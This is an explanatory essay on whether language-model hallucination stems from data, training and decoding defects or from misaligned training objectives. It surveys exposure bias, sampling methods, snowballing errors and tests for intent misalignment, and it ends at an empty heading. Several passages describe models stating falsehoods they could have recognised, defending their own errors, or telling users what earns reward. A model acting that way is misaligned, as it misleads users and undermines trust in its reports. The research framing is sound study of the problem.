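# Is language-model hallucination a decoding and data defect or an alignment failure?

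## What is hallucination, and when would it count as an alignment failure?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It hallucinates when its output is fluent but either false or unsupported by the source text it was given. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

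Before "hallucination" was applied to text generation, it had a favourable sense in computer vision, where it meant supplying detail to sharpen a blurred picture or fill in a missing patch. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces this history and explains that the word also suited unwanted text because, like a hallucination in psychology, the output seems real but has no basis. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute over the term. It cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage, and it also cites a philosophical objection that a model does not misperceive anything, because it is indifferent to truth to begin with.

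There are two main kinds of explanation for hallucination. On the defect view, it comes from fixable flaws in the training procedure, the data, the use of the source text, or decoding, which is the step that turns a model's probabilities into words. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want, and on the alignment view, the training objective itself makes a model prone to assert things it does not know. Better data and decoding would fix a defect but not a wrong objective.

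### How a language model learns to write

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3, a model from Meta, chooses among about 128,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole output as a product of these single steps:

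$$\pi(y \mid x;\theta)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j};\theta)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_j* is the *j*-th output token, *y_{<j}* is the sequence of output tokens before it, and *θ* represents the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a model gives "March" a probability of 0.1 after "She was born in", and then gives "1950" a probability of 0.02, the probability of "March 1950" is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002.

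Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the weights so that the texts in the training set become as probable as possible. In practice a program minimises a loss, the negative log-likelihood, over *N* training documents:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\log \pi(x^i_j \mid x^i_{<j};\theta)$$

Each term is a penalty for one token. The penalty is zero if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, about 0.7 if the probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The actual next token is always the one in the document, so if a web page has someone's birth date wrong, the penalty is lower when the model gives the wrong date a higher probability.

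Pretraining applies this loss to a large collection of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. The resulting base model mostly just continues documents. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

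That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on them with the same maximum-likelihood loss. Researchers also call this behavior cloning, because the model learns to reproduce what a human demonstrator did. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare several of the model's own outputs and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a score *r* such that the chance of a person preferring output *a* to output *b* is σ(*r_a* − *r_b*), where σ is a curve rising from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards outputs with high scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT this way, with 40 contractors, about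 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations and 33,000 for the comparisons. Lambert also describes a newer stage, in which the reward comes from checking an answer automatically, as one can in mathematics.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both score the model on text that someone else wrote. RLHF scores the model's own output, so it can penalise a made-up claim if the people comparing outputs notice it.

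### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful if it agrees with the source text given to the model, and factual if it agrees with the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) illustrates both with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as the likely rival, but one system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Maynez et al. call this an intrinsic hallucination because it misrepresents material from the source. Another system placed the election in 2016, a year the article never mentions. This is an extrinsic hallucination because it adds information that isn't in the source. The year is correct, so this detail is factual even though it is unfaithful. A summary that repeated an error from the article would be faithful but false.

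Authors have not always distinguished faithfulness from factuality, and some have used "factuality" for agreement with the source. The distinction also affects which evidence bears on which theory. Ji and colleagues wrote mainly about systems that receive a source, such as summarisers and translators, and treated hallucination primarily as a failure of faithfulness. Kalai and colleagues define hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which suits a chatbot answering from memory. The birthday question came with no source, so faithfulness does not apply to it.

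### Two accounts of the cause

The survey by Ji and colleagues is the fullest statement of the defect view, although they do not use that name. They first describe problems in the training data, which pairs each source with a reference text. The reference text is the human-written output that the model learns to reproduce. Developers often assemble these pairs by rule of thumb, so the reference text contains facts missing from its source. In WIKIBIO, which pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with the articles' opening sentences, 62 percent of those sentences add information that the box lacks. Duplicated passages also bias a model towards repeating memorised phrases. In some tasks, such as open-ended conversation, a good reply goes beyond the source, and a model learns to do this too.

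Ji and colleagues argue that hallucination can also arise from training and inference, even when the data is clean. The part of the network that encodes the input may learn wrong correlations. The part that writes the output may attend to the wrong passage and mix up two similar entities. Decoding methods that add randomness for variety are associated with more hallucination. Another possible cause is exposure bias, the mismatch between training on correct preceding words and generating from the model's own, possibly wrong, words. A model may also rely on parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights, over the input text. The survey also lists remedies, including filtered datasets, altered architectures, changes to decoding, and reinforcement learning with a suitable reward.

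In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) use "misspecification" for the gap between what a designer intended and what the designer implemented. Their example of misspecified training data is web text, which contains biases and factual errors that nobody wanted the model to learn. They also distinguish behaviour alignment, which means that a system does what people want, from intent alignment, which means that it is trying to. A system that is trying can still be wrong by mistake. They concede that no one can yet define "trying" mathematically, but their definition of deception doesn't depend on it. They call a false signal deceptive if the listener's response benefits the system, for instance through a lower loss or a higher reward, and an error otherwise. By that standard, an invented birthday would be deception if it earned the model a higher reward because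 a rater believed it, and an error if it gained the model nothing.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) connect falsehood more directly to the training objective. GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Plenty of human text contains that belief, so GPT-3 was doing well at its training task when it repeated it, and a larger model would do better still. By contrast, its arithmetic mistakes were failures at prediction, which Evans and colleagues expected scale to correct. They add in a footnote that people write "I don't know" when they themselves don't know, so imitating them does not teach a model to abstain when it lacks the answer. They classify the problem as a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the fault lies in the objective and would remain even if the model met that objective perfectly. They also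 call the argument speculative and treat truthfulness as a research problem distinct from alignment.

The two accounts overlap, though they use different terms. A reference text that the survey would call mismatched counts as misspecified data for Kenton. Maynez and colleagues, who were studying summarisers rather than alignment, had already observed that maximising the likelihood of the reference "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful". The accounts differ on what would reduce hallucination. On the defect view, cleaner references and better decoding should reduce it without any change to the training objective, whereas on the alignment view, some of it should persist in larger and better-trained models until that objective changes.

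### A test for misalignment

In the weak sense, an alignment failure occurs when a model's training objective differs from what people want. Ouyang and colleagues call the language modelling objective misaligned in this sense, because predicting the next token of a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They list making up facts among the consequences. Every hallucination by a model trained only on next-token prediction then counts as an alignment failure, including those that Kalai and colleagues argue would occur even if the training text had no errors. But this sense is too broad, because almost all machine learning optimises a stand-in for what its designers care about, and translation errors would therefore be alignment failures too.

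A narrower test comes from the paper on Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, call a model "intent misaligned" if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it meets two conditions:

- it is capable of outputting A instead;
- it is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

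"Capable" here includes latent capacity, which researchers can demonstrate by rewording the prompt or by fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used. Neither condition requires the model to wish to mislead. The conditions are sufficient for misalignment but not necessary, so a model that fails to meet them may still be misaligned.

Chen and colleagues tried the test on programming problems. They placed three worked examples before each task, either correct or containing a subtle bug, and found that Codex wrote worse code after the buggy ones. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Since the same model wrote better code after good examples, it was evidently able to do better. The buggy examples might instead have made the model perform worse because they were unusual input, which would be a lack of robustness. Chen and colleagues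 thought this unlikely to matter much, because code with ordinary bugs is common in the training data.

The test also applies to facts. Suppose a user asks for the birth date of Marta Vellin, an obscure botanist invented for this example, and wants an answer only if the model has one. The model outputs 9 May 1931, but the true date is 22 November 1934.

Suppose the weights hold the November date and a differently worded question brings it out. The model can then output what the user wants. If it also handles requests for facts differently from requests for fiction, it can detect that the user wants the real date, so it is misaligned by the test. One might object that this is harsh, because some failures to retrieve a fact may be like having a name on the tip of the tongue, and a person in that position isn't misrepresenting anything.

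Now assume that the weights hold no date for Vellin, but that the model's internal state differs between people whose dates it has and people whose dates it lacks. The user wants the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the date, and a little fine-tuning could teach it to do so using this internal signal. The model is misaligned here too, because it answered as if it had a date for Vellin when it had none.

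Finally, suppose the model has neither the date nor any such signal. Developers could still train it to output "I don't know", but it would then also say this about people whose dates it has. The model cannot tell when the user wants a date and when the user wants an abstention, so the second condition fails, and the invented date is an ordinary error rather than an alignment failure.

In the strong sense, a hallucination is an alignment failure when the output misstates knowledge the model has, either of the fact or of its own ignorance. Evans and colleagues similarly distinguish a truthful system, which states only what is true, from an honest one, which states only what it believes. For a model trained by maximum likelihood, the conclusions are as follows.

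| What the model has | Failure in the weak sense | Failure in the strong sense | Honest, as Evans and colleagues use the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right date | Yes | Yes | No |
| No date, but a signal that it lacks one | Yes | Yes | No |
| No date and no signal | Yes | No | Unclear, since it is hard to say what the model believes |

Whether an invented date is an alignment failure therefore depends on which sense of the term is meant, and in the strong sense it depends on the model's internals. Evans and colleagues, for practical reasons, wanted a standard that doesn't depend on those internals. They proposed judging systems on "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. Under that standard, a falsehood could still count as negligent if the model had no internal signal that it was likely false, provided the technology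 of the time made such a signal possible.

We cannot answer the strong question from the output alone. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe three ways a model could come to produce the sentence "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The model might lack the information, have learned in training that agreeing with users earns reward, or have a goal that the user's belief would serve. Shi and colleagues call all three deception because they define deception by its effect on the reader, and they place hallucination at the end of the scale where no goal is involved.

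Separating the cases takes experiments on the particular model. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) did this for three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers first asked trivia questions directly. If a model consistently answered correctly, they counted it as having the fact, then looked for equivalent prompts that produced a wrong answer. They checked the sorting with steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs and should help only where there is a fact to bring out. Steering cut hallucinations by as much as 22 percent where the model had the fact, and by less than 8 percent where it seemed not to. They also measured certainty. Where a model lacks the fact, a wrong answer given with low certainty resembles the model that lacks Vellin's date and could register the lack, and one given with high certainty resembles the model that could not. A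 correct answer is good evidence that a model has a fact, but repeated failure may only mean that nobody has yet found the prompt that brings it out.

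## Does training only on correct preceding words make models drift into invention?

Machine translation researchers were the first to look closely at how a model's output can stop reflecting its input. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (usually cited as Lee et al.) used "hallucinations" for translations that are "completely untethered from the source material". The paper showed that many common variants of the translation networks of the time could produce such output, and that adding altered examples to the training set (data augmentation) made it rarer. Exposure bias is one explanation for these hallucinations.

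### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

In maximum-likelihood training, a translation model predicts each word from the source sentence and the preceding words of the reference translation, even where it would have generated different words. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

In use there is no reference translation to supply the right word. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the simplest form of generation, in which the model always takes the most probable word, as

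$$w^g_{t+1}=\arg\max_{w}\,p_\theta(w\mid w^g_t,h_{t+1})$$

Here *w^g_t* is the word the model generated at step *t*, and *h_{t+1}* is the network's internal record of the text so far. In training, the reference word *w_t* replaces *w^g_t*. Ranzato and colleagues named this exposure bias, because training never exposes the model to its own predictions. After the model generates a wrong word, it must continue from a kind of text that was absent from its training. The next word is then more likely to be wrong too, and the errors accumulate.

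An obvious remedy is to include the model's own words in the preceding text during training. One early method, Data as Demonstrator, sometimes replaced the preceding reference word with the model's prediction but kept the next reference word as the target. That target may not fit what the model has written. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again. Ranzato and colleagues avoided this problem with MIXER, which scores whole outputs. It begins with ordinary training, then gradually applies reinforcement learning to more of each sentence, starting with the last few words.

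For German-to-English translation, MIXER raised the BLEU score from 17.74 to 20.73. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, on a scale up to 100. Data as Demonstrator reached 20.12, so training on the model's own words seemed to bring most of the gain. In headline writing, Data as Demonstrator did slightly worse than ordinary training, while MIXER did clearly better. The researchers did not measure hallucination, and MIXER had the advantage of training on the same score they used to evaluate it.

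### A medical translator reads the Koran

Wang and Sennrich (2020) measured this drift in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German-to-English model on medical text, then tested it on other medical text and on text from IT, law, subtitles and the Koran. Given the Koran verse "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner", which the reference translates as "So hearken not to those who deny (the Truth)", the model wrote "Do not drive or use machines."

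Teacher forcing encourages a model to rely heavily on the preceding words, because those words are always right in training. This reliance might lead to invention when the model translates a German prohibition. "Do not" is a reasonable start, but in medical leaflets a warning about driving often follows those two words. After "Do not drive", the words "or use machines" are likely whatever the German sentence says, so a model that relied heavily on the preceding words would finish the warning.

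To test whether exposure bias was responsible, Wang and Sennrich took models that had finished ordinary training and trained them further with minimum risk training, which uses the model's own translations. It minimises the expected loss, or risk:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{\tilde y\in \mathcal{S}(x)}\tilde P(\tilde y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\tilde y,y)$$

For each source sentence *x* with reference *y*, the model samples a set *S(x)* of candidate translations, four in this experiment. *P̃* is a candidate's probability, rescaled so that the candidates' probabilities add up to one. *Δ* is its loss, here one minus a smoothed BLEU score. Suppose there are just two candidates, a decent translation with a loss of 0.3 and an unrelated sentence with a loss of 1. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the risk is 0.72. Reversing those probabilities lowers the risk to 0.58, so training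 to reduce risk shifts probability away from the unrelated sentence.

Two native speakers of German graded the translations for fluency and adequacy. Wang and Sennrich counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source. The table gives the share of hallucinations. Beam size is the number of partial translations that the decoding program keeps at each step. Label smoothing is a common adjustment that trains a model to be slightly less than fully certain of each reference word.

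| Training | Medical text | Other domains, beam size 1 | Other domains, beam size 4 | Other domains, beam size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2% | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| The same, then minimum risk | not judged | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Maximum likelihood with label smoothing | 1% | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| The same, then minimum risk | not judged | 24% | 26% | 32% |

Both reductions were statistically significant at beam size 4, where the judges graded 500 out-of-domain translations per system. They graded 200 at each of the other beam sizes. The BLEU score on medical text barely changed (58.9 before and 58.8 after, with label smoothing), so a developer who tested only on familiar text would have seen no benefit.

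In a second experiment, Wang and Sennrich examined why the errors persist once they start. They gave the model out-of-domain sentences and compared the probabilities of two continuations, the reference translation and a "distractor", an unrelated sentence of the same length drawn at random from the medical test set. After ordinary training, the model gave the reference a clearly higher probability for only the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so the model barely penalised a wrong translation once it was under way. Minimum risk training raised the probabilities of both, but it raised those of the references more, so the gap widened. On medical text, the reference had a much larger advantage at the start, which would explain why the model so rarely hallucinated there.

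The distractor results also suggest why a wider beam search made hallucination more common. Suppose, with invented figures, that a correct five-word translation has a first word with probability 0.3 and four more with probability 0.2 each, while a stock medical sentence has a first word with probability 0.02 and four more with probability 0.4 each. The whole sentences then have probabilities of about 0.00048 and 0.00051. A narrow beam drops the stock sentence after its unlikely first word, but a wide beam keeps it and finally selects it as the more probable sentence. Minimum risk training reduced the effect but did not remove it. There are also possible causes other than exposure bias. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) had linked similar problems, such as the loss of translation quality with wide beams, to noisy training data and to sentences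 having many valid translations.

### How much of the problem is exposure bias?

Wang and Sennrich's results support their conclusion that exposure bias was "partially to blame" for hallucinations. With label smoothing and beam size 4, minimum risk training lowered the hallucination rate from 33 to 26 percent, so about four fifths of the hallucinations remained. The mismatch between training and use also exists on medical text, where hallucination was rare. Exposure bias seems to make a translation worse once it has started badly, but whether it starts badly depends more on whether the source sentence is unfamiliar.

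Even the fifth that disappeared may not be entirely due to exposure bias, because minimum risk training both trains the model on its own words and scores whole translations instead of single words. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) suggests that the scoring matters. It responds to Choshen and colleagues, who suspected that reinforcement learning improved translation by making likely words likelier, almost regardless of the reward. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer adapted a German-to-English model to a new domain, minimum risk training raised BLEU from 20.35 to 27.08 at beam size 5. A related method that gave every sampled translation the same reward left the score at 20.35, so training on its own output did not improve the model's score without information about which outputs were good. The reward-trained models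 also lost less quality with wide beams, but Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured BLEU, not hallucination.

Minimum risk training falls between the defect view and the alignment view. It replaces the maximum-likelihood objective, so it is more than a repair to data or decoding. But the new objective still rewards similarity to a human reference, and it does not measure truth or whether the model has the information it needs.

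### Does the model stop reading the source?

If exposure bias causes hallucination in the way that Wang and Sennrich suggest, a model that hallucinates should be relying on its own preceding words at the expense of the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this directly. Their method, layerwise relevance propagation, traces a prediction backwards through the network and divides it among the input words. The shares always add up to one:

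$$R_t(\text{source})+R_t(\text{preceding output})=1$$

Voita and colleagues gave English-to-French models fluent preceding words that had nothing to do with the source. Even a single random word caused a large drop in the source's share of influence on the prediction at every later position. The model with minimum risk training kept the highest source share when given these unrelated words, which fits the theory. Another variant separates the effect of exposure to faulty context from that of the reward. It was trained in the ordinary way, but with 10 percent of the preceding target words replaced by random ones, which teaches the model to cope with faulty context without scoring whole sentences. Its source share rose too. The share was also higher in models with more training data.

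However, the researchers chose the random words, and a model's own mistakes may be different. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) induced real hallucinations by adding misspellings, stray capitals or an extra word to English sentences before translation into Chinese. The source's share was slightly higher in these hallucinations than in the normal translations, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The hallucinations differed in that the model drew on a few source words, mostly near the beginning, and kept drawing on the same ones from step to step. A small detector built on these two signs also worked well on hallucinations from unaltered sentences, scoring 91.4 for German to English and 96.5 for English to Chinese, on a scale where random guessing scores about 50 and perfect separation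 scores 100.

However, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) found in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* that a low source share does help identify hallucinations. It doubled detection accuracy for the most severe ones. The two results may concern different mixtures of cases. Some translation models probably do continue from their own previous words, as the theory describes, while others still use the source but extract little information from it.

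There is further evidence that models process the source poorly when they hallucinate. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, froze an English-to-German model and tested how well they could predict the translated words from each of its layers. From the embeddings, the network's first numerical representations of the source words, accuracy was 39.0 percent across the out-of-domain test set but 28.6 percent for the sentences that led to hallucinations. This gap existed before the model had generated any words, and later layers of the encoder, which processes the source, did little to close it.

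Yan and colleagues then removed parts of the decoder, which writes the translation. They conclude that the damage lies in cross-attention, which connects the output to the source, not in self-attention, which connects it to the preceding output. This step is less convincing than the first. Removing cross-attention almost eliminated the gap, but it also cut accuracy in the final layer to about 5 percent, which leaves little room for any gap. Removing self-attention also shrank the gap in that layer, by half.

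*Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes a simpler trigger. Inserting an unknown-word marker into well-translated Romanian sentences badly damaged the English output, while inserting a common Romanian word did much less harm. The marker did the most damage when it came early. This fits both explanations, because the model cannot read the unknown word and an early mistake leaves more of the sentence to go wrong. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) connected hallucinations to rare training examples and noise in the training corpus.

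### Chatbots that defend their own mistakes

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still lists teacher forcing among the causes of hallucination in chatbots. The best-known evidence that chatbots build on their own errors comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" before showing any working. They were often wrong, and then explained the wrong answer with further false claims. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685.

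The researchers put each false claim back to the same model in a new conversation. ChatGPT identified 67 percent of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87 percent. The correct reply was always negative, so a general tendency to answer "No" could have raised these figures. But some replies also gave the correct fact, which that tendency would not explain. GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, and when asked separately it answered that he went to Bowdoin.

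Claims like the one about Hale meet the strong sense of alignment failure, in which a model misstates something it knows. They are harder to blame on exposure bias, because OpenAI had trained both models with RLHF, which uses the model's own output, and they still snowballed. A perfect predictor of human text might do the same, because people who have just given an answer usually go on to defend it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were staying consistent with what they had already written. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar explanation, in which false text earlier in a conversation strengthens a learned association with the wrong answer. Alignment researchers have discussed a related problem, "self-delusion", where a model treats its own output as evidence about the world.

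The models did much better when the prompt added "Let's think step by step", answering every senator question correctly and missing at most 10 percent of the prime-number questions and at most 30 percent of the flight questions. In most of the cases they still got wrong, snowballing occurred within the reasoning. Models that reason before they answer are now common, so the problem of starting with "Yes" or "No" matters less than it did in 2023.

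Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested snowballing on 111 answers in which one of three newer models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are often obscure. When the researchers replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent. As a control, they inserted a different wrong fact instead, and this worked just as well, so the drop is not strong support for snowballing. With the different wrong fact, 61 percent of continuations were free of errors, against 55 percent with the right fact, and the difference was not significant.

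When asked the question afresh, the models gave the right answer for only 2 of the 111 items, so they mostly did not know the answers and had not been defending claims they knew to be wrong. Sadi and colleagues note that any replacement might interrupt a chain of elaboration, or that some later claims might be separate inventions that happened to appear less often after new text. The effect also appeared in the one model of the three that reasons before answering, although with only 19 usable items. The two studies are compatible, since Zhang and colleagues chose tasks where a model could check each claim. But exposure bias does not explain the first false statement about an obscure fact.

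### Compounding error in theory, and training on a model's own output

The theory behind exposure bias has also changed. It belongs to imitation learning, the study of how systems learn tasks from demonstrations, where maximum-likelihood training is a form of behavior cloning. The classic worry was that errors grow with the square of the task's length. If a learner has a small chance ε of going wrong at each of *H* steps, its chance of making at least one mistake is about ε*H*. The first mistake can spoil up to *H* further steps, so the total loss can reach about ε*H*².

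Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic for the logarithmic loss that language models use. With *n* demonstrations by an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where *R* is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies, or ways of acting, that the learner can choose from. The length *H* does not appear. The reason is that adding up the logarithmic losses for single steps gives the loss for the whole sequence. A model that fits well therefore matches the distribution of whole texts, and its own output will resemble the demonstrations even though it never practised on that output.

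The result requires that one of the available policies match the expert exactly, that the same policy apply at every step, and that the learner face the same kind of task as in the demonstrations. Wang and Sennrich found the problem where the last condition fails, in a medical translation model given text from the Koran. The theorem is about how far the learner falls short of the expert, not about hallucination, so a model that faithfully copied an expert's false statements would have no shortfall. Foster and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated walking robot, an Atari game and a simplified language task.

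Training on a model's own output still often works better than fine-tuning on fixed examples. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text, and a teacher model predicts the next word at each point in that text. The student therefore gets feedback on every word, including those that follow its own mistakes, whereas minimum risk training gives one score per sentence.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, explain the advantage by supposing a noisy teacher, where each step of a demonstration has probability η of coming from a noise source instead of the true expert. The chance that a demonstration of *H* steps contains no step from the noise source is (1 − η)^*H*, or about one in a thousand when η is 0.2 and *H* is 31. They proved that the number of fixed demonstrations a learner needs grows roughly as the inverse of this chance, and so exponentially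 with length. When the learner can ask the noisy teacher about its own attempts, the number grows only as a power of the length. With a noisy teacher, their version of on-policy distillation clearly beat behavior cloning both in adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on the school mathematics problems in GSM-8K.

Human writing contains many mistakes, so the noisy teacher is a more realistic model of web text than the perfect expert. But Sriraman and colleagues did not measure hallucination either. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also uses mathematical reasoning datasets. Scores on these datasets measure how often a student model reaches the right answer, but not whether it abstains when asked for a birthday it does not know.

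## Does the way words are sampled cause false statements?

If false statements came mainly from decoding, the step that picks each token from the model's probabilities, developers could prevent most of them by changing a setting, without retraining the model. This would be the easiest of the fixes the defect view implies.

### Greedy decoding, temperature and nucleus sampling

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Plain sampling picks at random, so a token with a probability of 0.35 comes up 35 percent of the time. Temperature adjusts how random the pick is. The network first computes a score *u_l* for each token *l*, and the program divides these scores by the temperature *t* before turning them into probabilities:

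$$p(l)=\frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(u_{l'}/t)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a temperature close to 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three birth years. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18.

Greedy decoding produced poor text in a study by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, to generate 5,000 continuations of web pages. With greedy decoding, 74 percent of the continuations ended in a loop, repeating a phrase at least three times, compared with 0.3 percent of human text. Beam search also produced loops, and in one example it continued a story about unicorns in the Andes by repeatedly generating the name of a Mexican university.

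Each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so loops sustain themselves. Human writing also doesn't consist of the most probable words. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the words in a text. Human text scored 12.4, while text generated by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, scored 1.5.

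Plain sampling had the opposite fault, with a perplexity of 22.7. At each step there are tens of thousands of tokens that are individually very improbable, but together they have enough probability that the program regularly picks one. Continuing a news report about stranded whales, it produced a "umidauda migration", apparently a new species. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, removes this "unreliable tail". It keeps the smallest set of tokens *V*^(*p*) whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold *p*:

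$$\sum_{x\in V^{(p)}}P(x\mid x_{1:i-1})\ge p$$

The program then rescales the probabilities of the tokens in this set to add up to one, and samples from them. With *p* at 0.7, it would drop the third birth year and pick the other two with probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47. The set is larger where more words would fit. With *p* at 0.95, only 0.4 percent of GPT-2's texts ended in a loop, and perplexity was 13.1, close to the figure for human text.

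None of these measures concerns truth. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that dropping tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero "true probability", which means only that real text could continue that way. People sometimes write the wrong birth year, so a wrong year can meet this condition.

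### The cost in accuracy

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) made the loss of accuracy from random sampling clearer by comparing greedy decoding with nucleus sampling on base models of five sizes. The models continued sentences on topics covered by Wikipedia, and the researchers measured the share of named entities in the output, such as people and places, that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. This measure is rough because a true detail missing from the article counts as an error, but on 200 checked examples it agreed well with one researcher's judgement.

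The largest model, with 530 billion parameters, had an error rate of 33.3 percent with nucleus sampling (*p* = 0.9) and 20.9 percent with greedy decoding. The smallest, with 126 million, had rates of 63.7 and 48.6 percent. One randomly chosen word can make a sentence false, as when "1962" replaces "1961" in a sentence about Barack Obama's birth. But 16 percent of the largest model's greedy texts ended in loops, and repetitive text makes fewer distinct claims, so the two methods did not produce equally informative text.

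Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. Almost any opening can lead to a true statement, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is", few continuations are true. Their factual-nucleus sampling therefore lowers the threshold as the sentence proceeds. For the *t*-th token of a sentence it is

$$p_t=\max\{\omega,\;p\times\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

where λ sets how fast the threshold falls and ω is a floor that keeps some variety. With *p* = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.59 for the fifth, and it stays at 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. It returns to 0.9 at the start of the next sentence. The table gives results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Diversity is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across ten continuations of the same prompt.

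| Decoding | Entity errors | Diversity | Texts ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, with the settings above | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling recovered most of the accuracy lost to nucleus sampling, and its texts were much less repetitive than greedy ones. But the errors that remained under greedy decoding cannot come from random picks. The 530-billion-parameter model credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, and it invented a Lutheran minister father for Witwer. Lee and colleagues attribute such errors to wrong associations between entities that appear in similar contexts in the training text.

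Further training helped more than changing the decoding method did. The researchers trained the models on Wikipedia sentences, each prefixed with its article's title, and counted only the second half of each sentence in the loss. This lowered the largest model's error rate with ordinary nucleus sampling from 33.3 to 18.3 percent, below the rate for greedy decoding without the extra training.

### Three birth years

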